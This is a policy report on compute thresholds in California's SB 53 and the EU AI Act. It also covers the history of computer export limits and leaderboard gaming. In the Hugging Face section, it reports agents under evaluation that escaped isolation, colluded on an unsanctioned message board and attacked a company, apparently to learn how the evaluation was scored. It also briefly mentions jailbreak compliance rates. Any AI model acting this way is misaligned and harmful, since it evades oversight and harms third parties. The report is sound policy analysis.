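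California's SB 53 also counts post-training, so these models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one larger model, but the law would not require it to publish a report when it released these smaller ones, however capable they were.

Because Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, "most" could mainly refer to the smaller models in each generation, though the mention of models that advanced the frontier suggests otherwise. The word also allows for larger exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, replied in the same thread that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may well have exceeded 10^26. In an earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he had estimated 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a model that was "probably Mythos 5".

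The disclosure shows how far off a careful outside estimate can be. Nesov had put the first training run of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold, and now thinks the true figure could be a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10^25. Assuming 25,000 chips' worth of computing instead of 50,000 halves the estimate, and assuming slower 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit halves it again. A regulator would have treated the models as covered under the first estimate and exempt under the second.

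backslashN drew a broader conclusion, that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since then cut the requirement to a third. A competitor would still need 10^26 to match it. That is some reassurance for now, but one more improvement of the same size would take the requirement down to about 3 × 10^25.

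McCandlish connected the disclosure to regulation, saying that a California report from the previous month had found that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left out incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 and the break-in involved a competitor's models, though the lower threshold would probably also cover more of Anthropic's own models.

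### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and a few days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

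If OpenAI trained the models in the break-in with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 did not require it to report what they did as a critical safety incident, even though OpenAI is one of the largest AI developers in the world. This would undercut the purpose stated in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which is to let the government monitor and respond to new advanced capabilities that may threaten the public.

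Even with a lower compute threshold, SB 53 might not have covered the break-in. The law defines most critical safety incidents by death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The agents' message board might qualify because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception, but the company could have disputed this. California would need to change its definitions of both an incident and a frontier model to be sure that the next case would be reported.

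The break-in is also poor evidence about how much compute is dangerous. Hundreds of agents took part, and their success depended on the computing they used during the evaluation, how they shared information and weaknesses in the isolation. The same models, run one at a time, might have done nothing comparable. The case does show that models can cause harm before their developer releases them, so a law that takes effect only at release would have come too late.

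### California's proposed standards for all developers

Newsom had commissioned the California report in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The September order cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked alone and together to defeat companies' security protocols. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

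To address the scope problem, the agency starts with developers instead of models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agency's recommendation that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Companies would also undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

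None of the recommendations in that summary includes a threshold for compute, revenue or capability. Under a rule with no threshold, it would not matter whether the models in the Hugging Face break-in were trained with 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. Testing during development would also have covered them before release.

Read literally, "all AI companies" includes a three-person start-up that adapts a small open model to sort invoices, and independent testing at every stage could cost that company more than it earns. Legislators could set very light baseline requirements for such companies and add duties for powerful models, but they would still need a way to decide which models are powerful.

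They may have to settle it soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California is also trying to hold OpenAI responsible through a lawsuit, which doesn't depend on any compute threshold but comes after the damage. The state sued two days before the agency published its report, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

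### DeepSeek's reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

DeepSeek had published enough about V3, the model it turned into R1, for anyone to estimate the training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also lists 2.79 million chip-hours. The two figures are consistent if each chip averaged about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. If post-training made up a fifth of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues estimate, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24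 operations. That is less than half the EU's threshold and about a twenty-fourth of California's.

DeepSeek left its earlier research and experiments out of the total, as the European Commission's rules allow. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. If that is true, R1 benefited from compute that OpenAI had paid for, and no law would count it as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. It lists training on other models' outputs among the methods that have since weakened the link between compute and capability.

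R1 therefore disproves the idea that a model needs 10^25 operations to come close to the frontier. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in September 2025, found mixed evidence on whether R1 was dangerous. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A compute figure gives no indication of this willingness to comply. DeepSeek's models were, however, worse at hacking and software engineering than the best American ones, so they were less able to help an attacker.

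### Viruses designed by a small model

Evo 1 is a model that predicts DNA sequences the way a language model predicts text. It has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 300 billion letters of DNA from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. The usual formula puts its training compute at roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about one eight-thousandth of California's threshold.

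In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo 1 and its successor, Evo 2, to write complete virus genomes. They first trained the models further on relatives of a well-studied virus that infects *E. coli* bacteria. They had nearly 300 of the designs made as DNA and tested them in bacteria, and 16 produced working viruses.

The experiment shows that a biological model can have a very unusual ability at a scale where a general language model would have trouble writing a coherent essay. It doesn't show that a model this small could design a human pathogen. The viruses in the experiment can't infect people, and the developers had deliberately left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. A skilled laboratory also had to pick the designs and test them.

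Changing the general thresholds would hardly help, because both laws are about general-purpose models and Evo generates only DNA. For the same reason, the European Commission can't designate it individually. Only the threshold of 10^23 operations in Biden's executive order was meant for such systems. It would have covered the largest version of Evo 2, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, but Trump revoked the order a month before that model's release. The order wouldn't have covered Evo 1, which used an eighth of the threshold amount.

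### GPT-4.5, a large model that was soon unremarkable

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet, but didn't publish its training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had left the company, estimated the pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Multiplying The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4 by ten gives about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, which is about twice California's threshold and 21 times the EU's.

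Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On Anthropic's capability index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3, which followed in April, scores 149 despite a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5. Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so the three-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 means little, but o3's larger lead is harder to attribute to those differences.

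OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to software developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better for much less money. The EU's duties for such models began that August and California's in January 2026, so neither law imposed duties on OpenAI for GPT-4.5 while it was new. But under both thresholds, GPT-4.5 would have been treated as a greater concern than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

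OpenAI wrote in the first version of its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and did worse than the company's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. It later removed that passage. But GPT-4.5 did better than any other model OpenAI had tried on two tests of persuasion, one of which required it to talk another model into handing over money. A legislator worried about weapons could reasonably have ignored GPT-4.5, while one worried about fraud had some reason to look at it.

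### What other triggers would have caught

The table applies four possible triggers to the five cases. It treats each trigger as sufficient by itself, although revenue alone is not sufficient under SB 53.

| Case | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | Developer revenue above $500 million | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models below 10^26 | No | Probably, for the strongest | Yes | Yes, for those at the frontier |
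| Models in the Hugging Face break-in | No, by McCandlish's account | Probably | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | No | Probably not | Yes, once trained |
| Evo 1 | No | No | No | Only a specialised biological one |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the capability |

A revenue trigger works well for the first two cases because Anthropic and OpenAI are so large. California nearly adopted a similar trigger. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models that don't reach the compute threshold. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Under the enacted law, high revenue can add to a developer's duties, but it can't bring a developer under the law if none of its models reach the compute threshold.

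The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, lists 10^26 operations alongside several company criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 employees working on AI. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, which is 130 times the valuation figure, regardless of how much compute its models used. The non-profit institute behind Evo would be far below the financial figures. The measure has a separate requirement about frontier capability.

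Only capability tests have a chance of catching both DeepSeek-R1 and Evo 1, and the two models would need different tests, because a good score in mathematics doesn't show whether a model can design viruses. The Evo experiment was in effect a capability test, but researchers had to make hundreds of genomes, which no regulator could do for every new biological model. Officials could at least use a low compute threshold to decide which models trained on biological data to look at.

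The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A government that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of the models could do it. Running a model for 30 million tokens costs very little compared with training it, so an attacker could easily afford the longer attempt.

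Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A model's failure on a test will therefore become weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, while developers will need less compute to reach that ability.

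## What happened when other computing measures became limits or targets

The EU's compute threshold has imposed duties only since August 2025 and California's only since January 2026, so developers have had little time to adapt. Other computing measures have served as limits or targets for longer. The US government has limited exports of fast computers since the 1980s and of AI chips since 2022, and companies have competed for places on AI leaderboards since 2023. In each case somebody gained by getting a machine under a limit or a model higher in a ranking, which is the kind of situation Goodhart's law describes.

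### Computer exports, 1992 to 2006

US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, unlike training compute, is a measure of speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits back to 1992, when a company needed a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS. Only a few supercomputers existed then, and the government wanted to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

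The government kept up by raising the limit. From 1996 it set different limits for different groups of countries. The main steps for the group that included China, Russia and India were:

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 (before the country groups) | 195 |
| 1994 (before the country groups) | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
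| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

In *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, counted seven revisions to the export control threshold for computers between 1993 and 2002, and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years. The threshold therefore doubled about every ten months, faster than chips improved, partly because manufacturers were also putting more chips into each ordinary server.

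The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), the fact sheet for that year's increase, conceded that "there is no definitive line that separates levels of computing power" by military usefulness. Officials raised the limit because ordinary machines were about to pass it. The limit for military buyers was then 2,000 MTOPS. The Arms Control Association reported that a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, and that Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the next year.

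Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that went on sale in 1999, was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under US export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* recalls that this helped Apple's advertising. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) had already raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China to 12,300 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). For those buyers, an exporter mainly had to give the government ten days' notice, so "ban" overstates the restriction.

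Congress had created that notice requirement in its defence law for 1998, and had made the president wait six months before changing the computer speed that triggered it. In August 2000 President Clinton announced a new notice level of 28,000 MTOPS, which an October rule in the Federal Register (2000) justified by the wide availability of such machines. Because of the delay, the new level did not take effect until 26 February 2001, the month after he had announced a licensing limit three times as high.

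### What the auditors found

In *Export Controls* (December 2000), GAO concluded that the export control system was ineffective, mainly because the limit applied to individual machines. A buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000.

However, officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine. Buyers who used clusters to get around the limit therefore got a worse computer for military work.

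The formula was also inaccurate. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and ignored factors like how fast the chip could fetch data from memory. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 found that computers' actual performance differed from their ratings by up to a factor of two.

GAO also objected to how officials chose the limit. They expected an eight-chip computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the limit slightly above that. The law required the president to consider every military use of the computers that civilian buyers could now get without a licence, which were those between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. His report covered 22 uses. An earlier government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit, including 47 that ran on computers in the newly licence-free range.

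The 2002 increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, went further and anticipated computers that were not yet widely available. The administration said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, rated close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available within months. GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had named and found that only Unisys made one. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

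A reasonable argument for setting the limit by what is on the market is that a licence can't keep a computer from a country that can buy it elsewhere. But a limit set this way reflects only what is hard to buy. It also gives sellers a reason to exaggerate how common the next machine will be, and the Commerce Department didn't check such claims in 2002.

Replacing the formula took much longer than raising the limit. A Stanford study for the government had concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that it couldn't drop the measure without a change in the law. The replacement finally came in April 2006, after the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed on it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains two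 changes:

- The new formula left out short, low-precision operations. Ordinary chips had become good at these for sound and video, and counting them had overstated some computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two.
- It multiplied the speed of vector computers, a specialised design with more military value, by 0.9 and that of other computers by 0.3.

The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and any other computer at 2.5 trillion. Officials had chosen the weights by comparing how the two designs performed on representative tasks, so the rating was closer to what the government cared about. Even so, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report to Congress again did not fully cover availability, military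 uses and the effect on national security.

The 2006 revision also dealt with old figures that officials had not updated. One procedural rule still used 500 MTOPS, which they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Another still used 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s chip.

### The A800 and H800

By 2022 the government was worried about AI, for which the 2006 formula was badly suited. It counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, while developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers. For its new controls on chips for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore used a different score:

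performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer rate matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which constantly have to share their results.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could have escaped the rule by making the chip 4% slower at arithmetic, but it reduced the transfer rate instead. In November 2022, The Express Tribune quoted Nvidia as saying that its new A800 "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". Nvidia added that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips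 that could be reprogrammed to go faster.

In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the newer and much faster H100. The hardware site TechPowerUp gave these transfer rates for the version that plugs into a standard server slot:

| Chip | Performance score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
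| H100 (slot version) | Well above 4,800 | 600 | Yes |
| H800 (slot version) | Well above 4,800 | 300 | No |

How much the slower transfer rate hurt a customer depended on how long its chips spent waiting for data. Suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 hours, including 20 when the chips only transfer data. At two-thirds of the transfer rate, those 20 hours become 30, and the run takes 110 hours. A skilled team can lose less time by transferring data while the chips do other work, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3, the model behind R1, on H800s.

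The government rewrote the rule in October 2023, a year after issuing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* announced that the transfer rate would no longer count. A score of 4,800 now triggered the licence requirement by itself, so the requirement covered the A800 and H800. The government also added a test based on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to "preempt future workarounds". The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a further category for weaker chips that could still train large AI systems.

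The density test covers the case where a designer splits one powerful chip into several smaller ones. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 6 points per square millimetre. That is just above the government's threshold of 5.92 for chips scoring at least 1,600, so the half-size chip would need a licence too.

The 2022 rule may have been right to limit bandwidth between chips but set the limit too high. In the same rewrite, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on exempting chips that couldn't take part in very large training runs. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange only one gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. A limit like that would restrict large training runs far more than the A800's 400 gigabytes per second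 between chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter set of controls would have applied to a chip of its size. To stay below that limit, Nvidia made the H20 about 85% slower at arithmetic than the fastest H100. But the transfer rate no longer counted, so the H20 had the same 900 gigabytes per second as that H100. It also had fast memory, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or transfer rates. It began granting those licences in August.

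### The Leaderboard Illusion

Leaderboard ranks don't trigger licensing requirements, but a high rank brings customers and investors. The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about two million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The best of many scores is likely to be partly luck. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes. Chance alone moves a typical rating by about 6 points, so the highest of the 27 will on average be about 13 points too high. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, their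 scores ended up 17 points apart.

A 13-point lead means winning only 52% of comparisons, and new votes after release would gradually remove the part of the lead that came from luck. Private testing has a more lasting benefit if the versions really differ, because the company then learns which style voters prefer. The researchers also found that companies had unequal access to the votes and questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

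To test how much Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different data mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on a test built from Arena questions. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, more than twice as many. Another AI model judged the comparisons, so the gain may not carry over fully to human voters, but it is too large to dismiss.

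LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that this testing was open to every developer. It said it listed scores only for models the public could use, and it disputed the researchers' simulations and some of their counts. It also said that helping developers find out what people like is part of its service. That is a fair reason to allow testing, but it doesn't justify letting a company keep its weaker results private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but their recommendations, such as publishing every result and capping the number of private versions, would also apply to Cohere.

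Meta went beyond choosing the best score when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. It advertised a rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second. That rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, and the version that anyone could download was different. Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, so an agency that bought by rank would have received a model 30 places below the advertised one.

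A later audit, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), found that removing two of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to replace the model in first place. This shows that a company wouldn't need many fake votes when two models are nearly tied. It doesn't show that anyone has cheated, and because the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most, it doesn't show how far a rank moves by accident.

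### Training runs just below a legal line

No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a training run below a legal threshold to avoid the duties above it. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with such a strategy, but better methods and a limited supply of chips could explain it just as well. Anthropic also volunteered the information and supports a threshold ten times lower, which a company trying to avoid the legal duties would be unlikely to do.

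The lack of evidence that developers avoid the thresholds is weak reassurance, because avoidance would be hard to detect. With enough reliable figures, a researcher could look for bunching, meaning an unusual number of models just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. But leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough. If a developer cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.5 × 10^24, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two would put it anywhere from 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25. Errors of that size would spread any cluster of models across both sides of the threshold. So few models are near either threshold that a handful could also fall just below it by coincidence.

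Regulators have more power to ask questions, but they have the least information about models trained below the compute threshold, because developers don't have to notify the European Commission of those runs. Even an exact count of 9.5 × 10^24 operations would not show why the developer stopped there. To learn the reason, an investigator would need an earlier plan for a larger run, or messages in which staff discussed the threshold.

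A developer can also add capability outside the training run that the law counts, so it can stay below the threshold without giving up capability. Counting rules, such as the Commission's rule on private synthetic data, close some of these gaps, but they also rely on the developer's records.

### Which measures were cheap to change

The cases differ most in what people had to sacrifice to get the number they wanted.

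| Measure | What people changed | What they gave up | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed in MTOPS | Linked uncontrolled machines together | Ease of use and some performance | A new formula 11 years after the Stanford study, which still rated single machines |
| Chip transfer rate | Reduced it to 300 or 400 gigabytes per second | Some speed in large training runs | A new rule after one year |
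| Chip performance score | Cut arithmetic speed in the H20 | About 85% of the fastest H100's arithmetic | Licences for the H20 after 18 months |
| Leaderboard rank | Tested many versions and entered a specially tuned one | Little more than the cost of extra fine-tuning | New rules within days of the Llama 4 launch |
| Training compute | No established case | Little for a small cut, a lot for a large one | None yet |

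Making a large cut in training compute is like lowering a chip's performance score, but trimming a run that was slightly above a threshold is more like lowering the A800's transfer rate.

Officials also had to raise the computer export limits simply because computers improved. Most of the machines that passed 195 or 2,000 MTOPS weren't designed with the limit in mind. Growing training runs create the same pressure to raise fixed compute thresholds, while more efficient methods create pressure to lower them, because developers can reach the same capabilities with compute below the threshold. Export officials could ignore gains in software efficiency, because a faster program didn't change a computer's rating.

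Wide availability matters less for the AI laws than for export controls. Requiring an export licence is pointless once buyers can get the same machine elsewhere, but a developer can still publish a safety framework or report an incident when dozens of companies have similar models. Lawmakers can therefore leave a compute threshold in place as more models pass it, if they think the extra reports are worth reading.

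How fast a rule-maker reacted depended largely on where the number was written. LMArena could change its own policy in days. The Commerce Department could issue the chip rule with immediate effect, take comments afterwards and rewrite it within a year. The MTOPS formula was in an act of Congress, and it stayed in force for years after the officials who used it had stopped defending it. California's 10^26 threshold is also in a statute, while the EU's 10^25 threshold is somewhat easier to change because a delegated act can amend it.

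## How forecasts, lobbying and official reviews challenge the numbers

Training runs are outgrowing the AI thresholds much as computers outgrew the export limits. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. When it was published in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148).

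### Why the count keeps growing

Kumar and Manning estimated how much computing the world would devote to AI and then divided it among models of different sizes:

1. They combined two estimates of how fast this computing grows, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower one three times the weight, which produces about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to answering users, research experiments and other work.
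3. They assumed a share of each year's training compute for the largest run. In most past years it had been between 10% and 50%, and they allowed for smaller shares because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale.
4. They divided the year's training compute among larger and smaller models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

Those proportions had been fairly steady. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 operations. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of that year's training compute, and models in the next tenfold range down used 8.6%. The lower range used roughly a tenth as much compute in total, but each model in it also needed about a tenth as much, so each range contains roughly the same number of models. The number of models in each range is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the largest run's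 share of the year's training compute. If that share is 15%, each range gets about 15 new models a year.

A fixed threshold therefore covers more new models every year. Each tenfold range of compute above the threshold contains about 15 models, so the threshold covers about 15 when the largest run is ten times its size and about 30 when the largest run is 100 times its size. At 4.1-fold annual growth, a new range is added about every 20 months, as long as the largest run's share doesn't change.

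A relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far always covers the same tenfold range of compute, up to that largest run. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year above this threshold through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

The forecast probably misses some models, because the Epoch AI database behind it includes only those that are widely cited, expensive, popular, record-setting or historically significant. It also leaves out models that companies make by modifying others. But it counts models released only outside the EU, which the AI Act doesn't cover. The number of developers may matter more to a regulator than the number of models, since one company can often use the same safety procedures for several models.

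Later counts are too poor to test the forecast. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which publishes a regulatory news brief, cited Epoch for a count of 12 models above 10^25 in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30. Kumar and Manning had already found about 30 in Epoch's data a year before, and a cumulative count shouldn't fall to 12. The May article also says that compute grew 44-fold a year, which is ten times the usual estimate and looks like a misplaced decimal point. Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders typically overestimated its training compute, which is a reason to distrust even careful counts near 10^26.

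According to the forecast, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would keep the number of models above it low for only a short time. Two models would have been above it in April 2025, but the median forecast is 81 by the end of 2028, more than twice as many as were above 10^25 when Kumar and Manning wrote.

### The EU keeps 10^25

France and Germany pushed to raise the EU threshold so that their own companies would face lighter duties, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the figure, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets developers rebut the presumption, so these experts presumably wanted a more usable procedure. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September. It preferred to keep the question out of its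 package to simplify EU digital law, since it can change the figure by delegated act.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Bertuzzi saw the issue as an early test of whether the EU could keep the law current without making it unpredictable for the companies that have to plan around it.

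The Commission then began enforcing the law with the old figure in place. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), on 2 August it gained the power to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so one with €50 million could be fined up to 30% of a year's sales. This gives governments with small developers at home a reason to care which models are covered.

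*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these questions is about training compute, although compute helps determine which companies must answer such questions.

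The AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November. In a summary of the meeting, Uuk mentions a review of technological developments but no change to the threshold.

Anthropic's disclosure has since weakened the case for raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But at 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside the presumption. The Commission would have to designate them one at a time to keep them under the extra duties, while it was investigating Anthropic.

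Raising the compute threshold would usefully exempt many models that have fallen behind, but no threshold would exempt all of them and still cover the efficient models at the frontier.

Some campaigners care more about whether anyone checks the numbers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other non-profits pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute. In 2023 The Future Society recommended that stricter duties start at 10^24 operations, so it's unlikely to welcome a higher threshold, but its point about verification applies wherever the threshold is set.

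### Rebuttals and designations in practice

The Act was supposed to correct for a badly placed threshold case by case. Developers could argue that a model above the threshold didn't belong in the category, and the Commission could add models below it. So far, there appears to be no public record of a developer succeeding with such an argument or of the Commission designating a model below the threshold.

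There are innocent explanations. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and a developer whose rebuttal is unlikely to succeed saves money by complying. A company may also be reluctant to tell its customers that its model is far behind the most advanced ones, which a rebuttal more or less has to prove.

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would supply the missing count for the EU if it were complete. The list would not reveal every rebuttal, because a model whose developer made a successful rebuttal would be absent, just like a model that never reached the threshold.

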